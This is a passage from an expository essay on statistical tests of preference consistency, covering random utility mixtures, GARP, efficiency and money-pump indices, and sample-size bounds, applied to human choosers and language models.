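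The rejection shows that neither model applies a freshly drawn ranking to the whole menu, but this could be because the choices don't come from such rankings or because the model doesn't read every item. An analyst could separate the two explanations by running the test on the 153 pairs alone, since a model that reads only three items would still read both options in a pair. The result also depends on forced choice, because the prompt ruled out ties and refusals.

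### Pairwise evidence from people and models

Human choices have mostly passed this kind of test. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed 107 data sets in which groups of people had compared options in pairs, many of them from experiments designed to produce cycles. Twelve lay outside the polytope, only four of them significantly at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. These results are weak evidence about individuals, because pooling inconsistent people can hide a violation if their cycles run in opposite directions, though pooling consistent people can never cause one.

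Tversky's data, which come from individuals, are a better test. A ranking can satisfy at most four of the five comparisons in the cycle from a to e and back to a, so in a mixture of rankings the frequencies of those five choices sum to at most 4. For the subject described in the previous section, they sum to 4.10. With 20 answers per pair, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so an excess of 0.10 is weak evidence against a mixture, even though his majority choices form a perfect cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues found no significant violation in any of Tversky's subjects.

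Neither model of varying answers fits everyone. Brown and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment with 30 people, who had each answered ten pairs of lotteries 20 times. The original study had used a descriptive index to classify 18 of the people as intransitive. In the reanalysis, a mixture of rankings best described six people, and a single noisy ranking best described eight. For another seven, the best description allowed intransitive preferences. For the remaining nine, 200 answers per person were not enough to decide.

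Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that passing the triangle condition proves much less than it seems to. He imagines someone who answers the same three pairs in each of 100 sessions. In 66 sessions the answers form a cycle in one direction, and in the other 34 they form the reverse cycle. Every session is intransitive, yet the three frequencies are 66% each, so they pass the condition with a sum of 1.98 and nearly match those of the three-ranking mixture. Frequencies for separate pairs can therefore rule out a mixture but can't confirm one. Birnbaum recommends recording which answers occur together.

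The largest pairwise study of this question in language models is by Chawla and colleagues. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each, asking which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in four wordings and both orders, and gave repeated answers.

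The first test was whether one ranking with independent noise could explain the answers. Such a model implies strong stochastic transitivity, so the test compared the answers' average shortfall from that condition with the shortfall in artificial logs, where each choice depended only on the gap between the two items' overall win rates. The real shortfall was larger than chance allowed in nearly every combination of model and task. It remained significant when the wording and order were held fixed, so pooling across prompts did not cause it. The excess over chance ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral choices.

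Chawla and colleagues use "random utility" only for models that add independent noise to one set of scores, and they reject those models. The mixtures they propose instead are random utility models in the older, wider sense used here, so their result is evidence for random utility in that sense, not against it.

To test whether varying answers come from several rankings, they fitted up to five sets of Bradley-Terry scores to each model's answers, while allowing for a share of random answers. They then held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers to those pairs from the rest. The mixtures matched or beat a single set of scores in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral choices. For the moral choices, Gemma 4 31B needed one set of scores, while DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of 4.9.

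This is good evidence that several rankings predict these models' choices better than one does, but weaker evidence that the rankings exist inside the models. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated across items could produce the same pattern and that no independent evidence confirms the components. In their simulations the method recovered up to four components reliably but not five, so the figure of 4.9 means little more than "many". Predicting better than a single ranking also doesn't show that a mixture fits. Showing that requires testing the triangle conditions or the distance to the polytope.

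Song and colleagues did check those conditions, and most of their models satisfied them most of the time. Gemma 3 27B was the clearest exception, satisfying them in only five or six of 30 combinations. Instruction-tuned models satisfied weak stochastic transitivity more often than base models, in an average of 24.4 combinations against 19.9, but satisfied the random utility conditions less often, in 24.9 against 28.5. A likely reason is that base models choose each option about half the time in many pairs, which helps them meet the random utility conditions but leaves the majority choice in those pairs almost to chance.

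### Whether several rankings are already an inconsistency

A critic can reply that a system with several rankings is inconsistent by definition, so a majority cycle is enough to show inconsistency. If the model rejects an applicant under one ranking but would have accepted them under another, it doesn't help the applicant that both rankings were transitive.

Regenwetter and colleagues answer that "inconsistent" has two meanings. A chooser's preferences can change from one time to another, or they can contradict each other at a single time. The adviser appears inconsistent only in the first sense, and only because the student's log had no field for where she taught. The same defence works for a hiring model whose ranking changes with the job description. If the ranking changes at random between identical calls, no missing field can explain the change, and the critic is right that the model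 has no single standard for candidates.

The critic has an even stronger case on questions of fact, where at most one ranking can be right. In the populations task, Chawla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in components that accounted for 41% of its answers, and 41st in its main component. Both rankings are transitive, but both are wrong about Denver, which is the 19th largest city in the country. Moral questions are less clear. The human answers to the runaway-car task also split into components. The largest, with 59% of the comparisons, protected children and pregnant women, and the next, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. A model trained on writing by both groups may reproduce both views.

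An agent can be exploited even if its varying answers come from several rankings. Suppose it picks one of the three rankings at random for each offer in a money pump that follows the majority cycle. It accepts all three trades with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. If it kept one ranking for the whole round, it would refuse at least one trade. The harm comes from switching rankings between trades, even though each decision is rational under the ranking used to make it.

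The amount of evidence an analyst needs therefore depends on the claim. A majority cycle is enough to show that a system does not apply one ranking with some noise. The analyst needs frequencies outside the polytope to show that the system's answers could not come from any set of rankings, however often it switches between them.

Testing the intermediate claim, that the system changes its ranking in the middle of a task, requires a different kind of log. The analyst asks about all three pairs in one conversation and repeats this in new conversations. If the system keeps the ranking it starts with, no conversation will contain a cycle. If it draws a new ranking for every answer, a third of the conversations will, and eight conversations have a 96% chance of including at least one cycle. There is some reason to expect cycles, because when Song and colleagues gave 12 models a record of their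 last ten choices, the average number of combinations that satisfied the random utility conditions fell from 26.4 to 16.7 out of 30.

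## The view that the size of an inconsistency matters more than its existence

Most choosers contradict themselves if someone records enough of their choices. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) checked an experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP. Language models also contradict themselves over enough choices. In one experiment with GPT-3.5, 81 of 100 runs of 25 choices contained no contradiction. If ten such runs were independent and combined into one log of 250 choices, the chance that no run contained a contradiction would be 0.81¹⁰, or 12%. Choices from different runs could also contradict each other.

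An audit that tests only for the existence of a contradiction will therefore fail almost every system if it runs long enough, whether the system wastes a cent or half its budget. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, note that rich data rarely fit a ranking exactly, so the analyst needs to measure how far the data depart from one. Economists have proposed many measures, and three of them capture quite different things: how much the analyst must relax the test, how much money a trader could extract from the system, and how many choices the analyst must throw out to make the rest consistent.

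### Three measures of the same contradiction

Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index in 1973. It uses a relaxed form of GARP, in which buying xₜ reveals a preference for it over xₛ only if e·pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ, where e is between 0 and 1. At e = 0.9, for example, a purchase reveals a preference only over baskets that were at least 10% cheaper. The index is the supremum of the values of e at which the log satisfies this relaxed GARP.

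In the two-week coffee and tea example, the agent spent 5 dollars each week when the other week's basket cost 4. Both comparisons count, and contradict each other, as long as e is above 0.8, so the index is 0.8. In a longer cycle, each link has its own ratio of the cost of the rejected basket to the amount spent. As e falls, the cycle breaks when the link with the highest ratio drops out, which is the link where the agent could have saved the smallest share of its spending. The index for the whole log comes from the cycle that needs the lowest e to break. An analyst can find it by running the GARP test at 0.5, then at 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and so on. Ten tests give the index to within 0.001.

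The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed in 2011, adds up the savings around a cycle and divides them by the spending:

MPI = Σ pₜ·(xₜ − xₜ₊₁) / Σ pₜ·xₜ,

where t runs around the cycle and the last purchase is followed by the first. In the example, a trader could buy each basket for 4 dollars in the week when it is cheap and sell it to the agent for 5 when the prices change. The trader makes 2 dollars on 10 dollars of spending, so the index is 20%.

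A log usually contains several cycles, and Echenique, Lee and Shum recommend reporting the average or median of their money pump indices. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three purchases costing 11, 9 and 15 dollars. They contain three cycles, with indices of 25%, 12.5% and 20%, which average about 19%. The efficiency index for the same purchases is 7/9, or about 0.78.

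Averaging over every cycle quickly becomes impractical as the number of purchases grows. Twenty-five purchases have more than a trillion potential cycles of length ten alone, and Smeulders and colleagues proved in 2013 that computing the exact average is NP-hard. Researchers have therefore used only short cycles or only the largest and smallest values. Kader instead orders the purchases randomly and uses that order to select a small set of cycles from which all the others can be built. Each cycle is then weighted to correct for how often the method selects it. Repeating this with new random orders gives an estimate that approaches the true average. For 396 households whose supermarket purchases violated GARP, the calculation took seconds, and the results were close to those from cycles of at most four purchases.

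The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the choices that a single ranking can explain. A single ranking can explain either of the two coffee and tea purchases but not both, so the index there is one half. For the picks among Avery, Blake and Casey, it is two thirds. As *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) points out, this index only counts choices, so it doesn't depend on how the analyst shrinks a budget. That makes it the natural measure for choices without prices, such as hiring decisions.

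The Houtman-Maks index also avoids the trouble with counting cycles. The chooser who prefers the larger of two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception, scores 5,150 of 5,151 whether that exception creates one cycle or 100. However, the index gives a contradiction over one cent the same weight as one over a thousand dollars. Finding the largest consistent set of choices is also NP-hard in general, although Kader notes that modern solvers usually handle it quickly.

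### Scores from logs of different lengths

Suppose the agent with 5 dollars a week keeps shopping for two more weeks. The table gives each purchase and the three indices for the log up to that point.

| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Boxes bought (coffee, tea) | Efficiency index | Average money pump index | Houtman-Maks index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | 0% | 1 of 1 |
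| 2 | 1 | 2 | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 20% | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.50 | (0, 2) | 0.7 | 29% | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | (3, 2) | 0.7 | 29% | 3 of 4 |

In week 3 the agent bought two boxes of tea when its week 1 basket would have cost only 3.50 dollars. In week 1 it could have had those two boxes for 2 dollars. This is a worse contradiction than the first, so the efficiency index falls. The Houtman-Maks index rises, because dropping week 1 removes every cycle. The week 4 purchase adds no contradiction, so it raises the Houtman-Maks index again and leaves the other two indices unchanged.

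The efficiency index cannot rise as the log grows, because if the first 25 choices violate the relaxed test at some e, they still violate it in a log of 50. The average money pump index and the consistent share can rise or fall. A new purchase may add mild cycles that lower the average money pump index, or a contradiction that lowers the consistent share.

A chooser who scores 0.87 over 50 choices is not necessarily less consistent than one who scores 0.96 over 25. Aguiar and Kashaev report an average efficiency index of 0.87 for their 154 people, but the gap between that figure and the higher averages from shorter experiments reflects differences between the experiments as much as differences between the people. One remedy is to draw many random sets of 25 choices from the longer log, score each set and report the average.

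Logs of equal length may still not be comparable if their budgets differ. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) describes a consumer with two preference rankings. One puts 98% of spending on the second of three goods, and the other puts 98% on the third. This consumer has an efficiency index of about 0.2 under one pair of price lists, but another pair, made from the same three prices in a different order, produces no contradiction. An auditor comparing two models should therefore give both the same budgets, which is easy with AI systems and almost impossible with shoppers.

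### What a score of 0.8 means

Many papers describe an efficiency index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of income. Echenique objects that money is wasted only if the consumer could have reached some goal for less, and no single utility function can be that goal because none fits the choices. The index also doesn't measure what the consumer would have saved by buying the same baskets at better times. In his example, a consumer spends 1 dollar in each of two periods. The second period's basket would have cost 50 cents in the first period, and the first period's basket would have cost 80 cents in the second. The index is 0.8, which implies 20% waste, but swapping the baskets would save 35%. Both figures are 20% in the coffee and tea example only because the two weeks mirror each other.

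Polisson and Quah reply with a more exact reading, which Echenique accepts. Under any well-behaved utility function, a consumer with an index of 0.8 made at least one purchase where they could have reached the same utility by spending about 20% less. Under some such function, they could not have saved more than marginally over 20% on any purchase. The index therefore describes the worst purchase under the most favourable utility function, which may be far from the consumer's average loss. Dziewulski also offers a psychological reading, in which the index reflects how poorly the consumer can tell similar baskets apart.

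This does not answer Echenique's second criticism, that the index can rank choosers wrongly. He imagines Alice and Bob, who have the same two rankings. Alice follows her main ranking in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches between the two every period. Both score 0.8, because one bad contradiction is enough to determine the index. The Houtman-Maks index does distinguish them, with scores of nine out of ten for Alice and five out of ten for Bob.

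Another of his examples is harder to repair. A consumer with two rankings splits spending between the first two of four goods under one ranking and between the last two under the other. When Echenique changes the splits to move the rankings further apart, the efficiency index rises from about 0.42 to 0.50, and the money pump index also improves. This pattern depends on the prices, but he shows that they don't have to be chosen precisely.

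There is also no natural pass mark. Varian once suggested 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons". A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 need not be the same improvement as one from 0.80 to 0.85. Echenique recommends reporting several measures with their strengths and weaknesses. That seems right to me for audits too, because a single index would hide either Alice's steadiness or the cost of her one lapse.

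### Exact ties

The efficiency index can equal 1 even when the log violates GARP. Suppose coffee and tea each cost 1 dollar in week 1, and the agent buys 2 coffees and 1 tea when 1 coffee and 2 teas would also have cost 3 dollars. In week 2, coffee still costs 1 dollar but tea costs 2, and the agent buys 1 coffee and 2 teas for 5 dollars when its week 1 bundle would have cost 4. The week 2 choice reveals a strict preference that contradicts the week 1 choice, so the log violates GARP. But multiplying the budgets by any e below 1, even 0.999, puts the week 1 alternative out of budget. That removes the week 1 comparison and breaks the cycle, so the index is 1.

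The random prices that Andrews recommends for avoiding exact ties also solve this problem. Without ties, at every link in a violating cycle the bundle passed over was strictly cheaper than the one chosen, so the highest ratio in the cycle is below 1, and so is the index. An index of 1 therefore means, with probability one, that the log satisfies GARP. His lemma requires independently drawn prices, fully spent budgets, and choices that each depend only on that week's prices and income.

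An analyst can break these conditions without noticing by rounding prices to whole dollars, which makes ties common again. Asking all the questions in one conversation can also break them, because the earlier prices stay in the model's context and it may choose a basket that ties with one of them.

The money pump index does detect the inconsistency in the example with the tie, where it is 1 dollar in 8, or 12.5%. But it can jump, whereas the efficiency index changes smoothly. If (1, 2) had cost one cent more in week 1, the agent could not have afforded it, the cycle would not exist, and the money pump index would be zero. Andrews considers these jumps a drawback of using the index as a training signal, because a tiny change in what a model buys can change its score abruptly.

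### Allowing for errors in the record

In 1985 Varian asked how inaccurate the data would have to be for a consistent chooser to have produced them. The analyst looks for the smallest changes to the recorded quantities that remove every inconsistency, then judges whether errors of that size are plausible.

For the original coffee and tea purchases, the smallest repair changes (2, 1) to about (1.8, 0.9) and (1, 2) to about (1.2, 2.1). Both baskets then cost 4.50 at week 1 prices, and a slightly larger change removes the contradiction. The squares of the four changes add up to 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.1. If the true purchases were consistent, the squares of the actual errors must add up to at least 0.1.

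Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Their sum of squares divided by σ² exceeds 9.49 only 5% of the time, so the analyst can reject consistency if 0.1/σ² is greater than 9.49, which requires σ to be below about 0.10 boxes. If the records are less accurate than that, recording errors could explain the contradiction. The 9.49 threshold rises with the number of quantities, to 67.5 for 25 purchases of two goods, so this test, unlike the efficiency index, accounts for the length of the log.

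Software can record an AI agent's orders exactly, whereas household surveys contain many errors. The method is still useful if the analyst treats any errors as the agent's slips in carrying out a stable preference. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, let models choose from a list because they often made arithmetic mistakes when they had to work out an answer that met a constraint. An analyst can also estimate σ directly by giving the agent the same budget many times. If the number of boxes it orders varies by half a box from call to call, two purchases that would be consistent after changes of 0.2 boxes are weak evidence of inconsistent preferences.

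### Scores for language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made these indices popular for language models, though its experiment is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Each run had 25 budgets, with 100 runs in each of these four domains, all at temperature zero. The study gave the same tasks to 347 people.

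| Domain | GPT-3.5 runs without a violation | GPT-3.5, average efficiency index | People, average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Social | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 |

The social task shows why the size of a violation matters. Nineteen of its 100 runs contained a contradiction, but the contradictions were small. The overall average of 0.997 means that those 19 runs averaged about 0.98, so relaxing their budgets by about 2% was typically enough to remove every violation.

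The high scores depended on the format. When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, with the same budgets, the averages fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. When they replaced the free division of points with a list of 11 options, the averages were between 0.780 and 0.908. People's scores also fell, but by less. Chen and colleagues also name the two-good design as a limitation. It hides longer cycles and is much simpler than filling a supermarket basket.

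Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve newer models on choices between investments with different returns and risks. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. But moving an investment to another position in the list, or adding a third that was worse in every respect, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, and it reversed only when the model was close to indifferent. This supports measuring the size of an inconsistency, since a contradiction between two nearly equal investments costs the owner little money.

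Moral choices produced much weaker results. Seror asked 39 models five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings or to use personal data without consent for a large social benefit. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose one set of five answers from 100 alternatives. A budget-like constraint, which changed from round to round, meant that moving one answer restricted the others.

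Seror expected even a consistent model to show some violations, because its preferred answer under a constraint might not be among the 100 listed. He therefore compared each model's consistency index with the scores of artificial choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Two models scored higher than 99% of the random choosers, and another five scored higher than 95%. If all 39 models had answered at random, about two would have passed the 95% mark, and the chance of seven or more passing would have been less than 1 in 200. So some of the models very probably had a degree of order in their moral choices. But the other 32 did not clearly beat random choice, and beating random choice is a much weaker test than fitting one ranking closely.

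### Taking money from a model

A money pump index is calculated from a log, and a trader may not be able to collect the money. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that a trader can profit from a cycle only if each preference in it is worth more to the agent than the fee for the trade. Suppose a hiring agent would pay up to 500 dollars to swap Blake for Avery, 300 to swap Casey for Blake, and 50 to swap Avery for Casey. A trader who charges the same fee for every swap can take at most 150 dollars per round, while one who sets a separate fee for each can take up to 850. The first figure depends on the weakest preference, like the efficiency index, and the second adds up the amounts for all three, like the money pump index. A tester can therefore measure the size of a cycle in choices that have no prices by raising the fees until the agent refuses.

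An agent might also see the trap coming and refuse the first trade, or stick to a plan made in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) answers that foresight blocks only the standard version of the pump and that other versions work on agents who look ahead. Whether a language model can avoid the trap depends partly on whether it can see its earlier trades. Chadwick and colleagues exploited models' cycles and also proposed repairing the models' outputs before anyone trades on them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test that lets the model decide whether to make the repair. The test asks a model which resource it prefers in every pair of game resources, lists the cycles, and asks whether it wants to change its preferences to remove each one.

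An AI system that bet according to its stated probabilities could lose money in a similar way. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's return was to fall in various ranges. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but gave the combined range 0.8167. A trader who bet a third of a dollar on each of the two ranges and a third against the combined range would gain 1.1 cents whatever the stock did. The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ran from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' accuracy differed much less. The bets were hypothetical, and the profit is a measure of incoherence. Like the efficiency index, it can only get worse or stay the same as the analyst adds questions.

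Some measures count money that a consistent buyer would also lose. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) proposes measuring the total a trader could extract, using a stricter condition than GARP. Polisson and Quah show how the two conditions differ with a consumer who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost 1 dollar, and two units of each when both cost 2. Swapping the baskets would cut the total bill from 10 dollars to 8, but the log satisfies GARP. The consumer might have wanted more food the second time because of a holiday. If an AI model had made these purchases for its owner, an auditor who counted the 2 dollars as inconsistency would penalise the model for buying more when its owner needed more.

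All these scores describe one pass through a log, but a trader can repeat the same offers, perhaps to thousands of copies of an agent. If an agent loses 1% of its remaining holdings each round, it loses 63% in total over 100 rounds. A small index therefore limits the loss only if something else, such as a record of past trades or a spending cap, stops the trader from repeating the cycle.

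## What a log without contradictions shows

Suppose a hiring model always gives the same answer to the same question. An analyst picks triples of candidates at random, asks the model about all three pairs in each, and finds no cycle. If 1% of all possible triples were cyclic, the probability of finding no cycle in k random triples would be 0.99ᵏ, which first falls below 5% at k = 299. After 299 triples without a cycle, the analyst can therefore claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the model's triples are cyclic.

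| Share of triples that are cyclic | Random triples needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 25% (expected if the model tossed a coin once for each pair) | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These counts are the same for 20 candidates as for 500. With 20 candidates, asking about all 190 pairs is better because it shows whether each of the 1,140 triples is consistent. With 500 candidates, there are 124,750 pairs, but checking 299 random triples requires asking about at most 897 of them.

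The claim takes few logged choices to support because it is weak. Five hundred candidates form 20,708,500 triples, so a 1% rate would still mean about 207,000 cyclic triples. Sampling triples at random is also a poor way to find a rare but serious fault. If the model follows a ranking of the 500 except that it picks the worst candidate over the best, 498 triples are cyclic, which is only 0.0024% of the total. The analyst would need about 125,000 random triples for a 95% chance of finding one.

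### Proving that a ranking exists

Three choices can prove that a deterministic system has no strict ranking, but proving that it has one takes nearly every pair, because two missing pairs that share a candidate leave room for a cycle. Suppose the log leaves out Avery and Blake, and Blake and Casey. If it also leaves out Avery and Casey, the three missing answers could form a cycle. If it shows that the model picked Avery over Casey, the model might still pick Casey over Blake and Blake over Avery, completing a cycle. If the model picked Casey over Avery, the missing answers could complete a cycle in the other direction.

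A log that rules out every cycle can therefore omit at most one pair per candidate. With n options, that is at most n/2 pairs, rounded down, so the log must contain at least

n(n − 1)/2 − ⌊n/2⌋

pairs. For 20 options this is 190 − 10 = 180. Even 180 pairs are enough only if the analyst is lucky, because the two candidates in each missing pair must turn out to be neighbours in the ranking. If a third candidate ranks between them, the missing answer could complete a cycle with that candidate.

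An analyst who assumes consistency needs far fewer questions. The best sorting methods rank 20 options in at most 62 comparisons, because they never ask a question whose answer already follows from earlier ones. A firm that ranks its applicants this way therefore gets a log without contradictions whatever the system answers, so the log can't show whether the system's preferences are consistent.

With many options, the analyst can get a guarantee between these extremes. Suppose every ranking conflicts with at least 5% of the answers the model would give. Any particular ranking then fits k randomly chosen pairs with probability at most 0.95ᵏ. There are n! rankings, so the probability that any of them fits is at most n! × 0.95ᵏ. For 500 options, this bound falls below 5% at about 51,000 pairs, or 41% of the total. If some ranking fits that many random pairs, the analyst can be 95% confident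 that one ranking matches more than 95% of the model's choices. For 20 options, the formula gives 884 pairs, but only 190 exist, so the analyst can simply ask about every pair.

### Agents that spend at random

Spending data can never cover every possible choice, because there is always another combination of prices. Economists have therefore compared the consumer with an imaginary one who has no preferences. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, trace the idea to Gary Becker, who in 1962 described consumers choosing at random on their budget lines. In 1987 Stephen Bronars used it to measure the power of the test. The analyst takes the budgets from the real log, draws a random basket on each to make an artificial log, and counts how often such logs violate GARP.

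Suppose the agent in the coffee and tea example can buy fractions of a box and picks a random point on its budget line each week. In any week, it has a 1/3 probability of buying more of the expensive product than of the cheap one. Its two purchases contradict each other only if it does this in both weeks, which has probability 1/9. A random agent therefore passes the two-week test 89% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence of consistent preferences. Repeating each price list makes a random agent less likely to pass.

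| Weeks, half at each price list | Chance of detecting an agent that spends at random | Chance of detecting an agent that buys more of the dearer product in 10% of weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 1% |
| 10 | 75% | 17% |
| 20 | 97% | 42% |

The last column shows the weakness of Bronars's benchmark, which measures a test's power to detect an agent that spends at random. People are more likely to suspect a purchasing agent of occasional lapses from sensible habits, and a test with 97% power against the random agent misses the lapsing one more than half the time. Passing a test with high power on this benchmark therefore rules out only one very crude kind of inconsistency.

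Gauthier and colleagues describe two attempts to do better, both by Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh in 2013. One draws the artificial choices from real subjects' choices, so the imaginary consumer's habits are at least realistic. The other, the Afriat Power Index, measures how far the analyst would have to change the budgets before a clean log produced a violation, so it needs no imaginary consumer. When the agent bought more of the cheaper product each week, each basket cost 5 dollars and would have cost 7 in the other week. The budgets would have to grow by 40% before the purchases contradicted each other, so the agent was never close to a violation.

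### Agents that spend smoothly

Gauthier and colleagues replace the random spender with a much larger class of alternatives, which contains every agent whose purchases change smoothly with prices and income. Let x(p, I) be the basket an agent buys at prices p and income I. The agent's spending is smooth if there is a constant L, called the Lipschitz constant, such that

‖x(p, I) − x(p′, I′)‖ ≤ L × (distance between (p, I) and (p′, I′)).

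If L is 2, for example, raising one price by 10 cents changes the basket by at most 0.2 boxes. The distance between two agents is the distance between the baskets they would buy, averaged over budgets drawn from the analyst's distribution. An agent is more than ε away from consistency if it is more than ε from every smooth utility maximizer.

The analyst draws the budgets independently at random. With ℓ goods, the test then detects any smooth agent more than ε away from consistency, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of purchases of the order of

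(1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)].

The proof shows that the analyst can learn the agent's behaviour. A smooth spending rule cannot change much between nearby budgets, so with enough random budgets, every smooth rule that fits the log must be within ε of the agent's true rule. If the true rule is more than ε away from every utility maximizer, no smooth utility maximizer can fit the log, and the test rejects. The test never rejects an agent that maximizes a smooth utility function.

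The power is ℓ + 1 because a budget consists of ℓ prices and an income. Two budgets can lead to baskets more than ε apart only if the budgets themselves are more than ε/L apart, and the number of budgets that can be spaced that far apart grows like (L/ε)^(ℓ+1). Greater precision therefore requires many more choices as goods are added. Ignoring the logarithm, halving ε multiplies the main term by 32 with two goods, 128 with four and 8,192 with ten. If doubling all prices and income together leaves the agent's purchases unchanged, the power drops to ℓ and each of those figures halves. Greater confidence requires few extra choices by comparison, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

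The formula gives an order of growth without the constant, so it can't be used to calculate a number of purchases. Strictly, it also applies only to a test of whether the log fits a utility maximizer whose spending, like the agent's, changes no more abruptly than L allows. Gauthier and colleagues say that for utility maximization this test reduces to Afriat's inequalities, and therefore to GARP. But the utility function that Afriat's theorem guarantees may imply more abrupt changes in spending, so GARP could pass a log that the stricter test would reject.

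### What smoothness buys

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra's 2006 paper *Learning from Revealed Preference*, which supplied the proof technique, showed that the class of all demand functions is too flexible to learn from a finite sample with a general guarantee, but that smoother classes are learnable. Gauthier and colleagues extend the second result to agents that need not maximize anything, which turns a theorem about prediction into one about detecting inconsistency.

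In *On the Falsifiability and Learnability of Decision Theories* (2020), Pathikrit Basu and Federico Echenique measure a theory's flexibility by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of questions for which the theory can explain every possible combination of answers. For strict rankings of n options compared in pairs, this is n − 1, the largest number of pairs that can avoid forming a closed loop. For expected utility, in which the chooser weighs each outcome by a single set of probabilities, the dimension grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the world. For one popular generalization, in which the chooser considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst, the dimension is infinite once there are at least three states. A log can therefore be arbitrarily long and still contain only questions whose answers, whatever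 they were, could not have contradicted that theory.

Gauthier and colleagues also simulated 500 consumers who each spend fixed shares of income on four goods, which is consistent with maximizing utility. They then added a distortion that kept total spending on budget but broke the symmetry between price effects that utility maximization requires. Incomes ranged from 1 to 6 and prices from 0.01 to 10, a wider range of prices than real data usually contain. For distortions scaled from 0.02 to 0.25, they looked for the smallest number of purchases at which the test rejected at least 90% of the consumers.

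One of their fitted curves, read with natural logarithms, implies about 110 purchases for the smallest distortion and about 31 for the largest. For a test of expected utility, the corresponding figures are about 29 and 6. They suggest that the expected utility test's greater sensitivity may partly explain why people so often pass GARP but fail expected utility. A model that passes GARP and fails expected utility on the same number of choices may therefore be no closer to GARP than to expected utility.

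In the simulations, the required number of purchases rose less than fourfold as the distortion shrank by a factor of 12.5, while the main term of the theorem's formula allows for a several-million-fold rise. The theorem has to hold for the worst smooth agent, and the simulated distortion was evidently far from the worst.

Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems as existence results. To use the formula, the analyst must know both L and the distribution of budgets. Someone testing an AI agent chooses the distribution, but a finite log gives only a lower bound on L, because the agent may change its purchases abruptly between two budgets that nobody tried. An agent that buys only whole boxes has no finite L, since a tiny change in price can make it swap one box for another. Before relying on the result, an analyst should let the agent divide its money finely and test many closely spaced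 prices, but should still treat L as an assumption.

### Putting the burden of proof on consistency

A log without contradictions is even easier to misread when the system's answers to the same question vary. The usual tests assume that the system satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and reject that hypothesis only on strong evidence. A small log almost never provides such evidence, so a system can pass because the analyst asked too few questions. Toyoda instead takes as the null hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity fails. The analyst then concludes that it holds only if the answers rule out a cycle in every triple of options.

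Suppose the log has n answers for each pair. Let r be the share of answers in which one option beats another. The evidence that the true frequency differs from one half is

D(r) = 2n [r ln(2r) + (1 − r) ln(2(1 − r))],

which is zero when r is one half and grows as r moves away from it. A cycle of Avery over Blake, Blake over Casey and Casey over Avery requires all three frequencies to be at least one half. The analyst therefore adds up D for those of the three shares that fall below one half. For the reverse cycle, the analyst adds up D for the shares above one half. The smaller sum measures how strongly the answers contradict a cycle in that triple, and the test statistic T is the smallest such value over all triples. At a 5% error rate, the analyst declares the system transitive if T is greater than 4.23. At 1% the critical value is 7.29.

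Suppose that in 100 answers per pair the model picks Avery over Blake 58 times, Blake over Casey 58 times and Avery over Casey 61 times. The 61 answers alone contradict the first cycle, with D = 4.88. The two 58s together contradict the reverse cycle, with D values that sum to 5.14. T is 4.88, so the analyst can conclude that weak stochastic transitivity holds. If the model had picked Avery over Casey 60 times instead of 61, T would be 4.03 and the analyst could conclude nothing.

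The critical value is the same for three options as for 300. If the system has a cycle, the analyst can wrongly conclude that it is consistent only if the value for the cyclic triple exceeds 4.23 by chance, and adding other triples cannot raise T. Extra options do reduce the test's power, because every triple of a consistent system has to exceed 4.23. Toyoda proves that the risk of missing a consistent system goes to zero if its distance from the nearest intransitive one, Δ, is large compared with √(ln m / n), where m is the number of options. Whether a smaller Δ would be enough is an open question.

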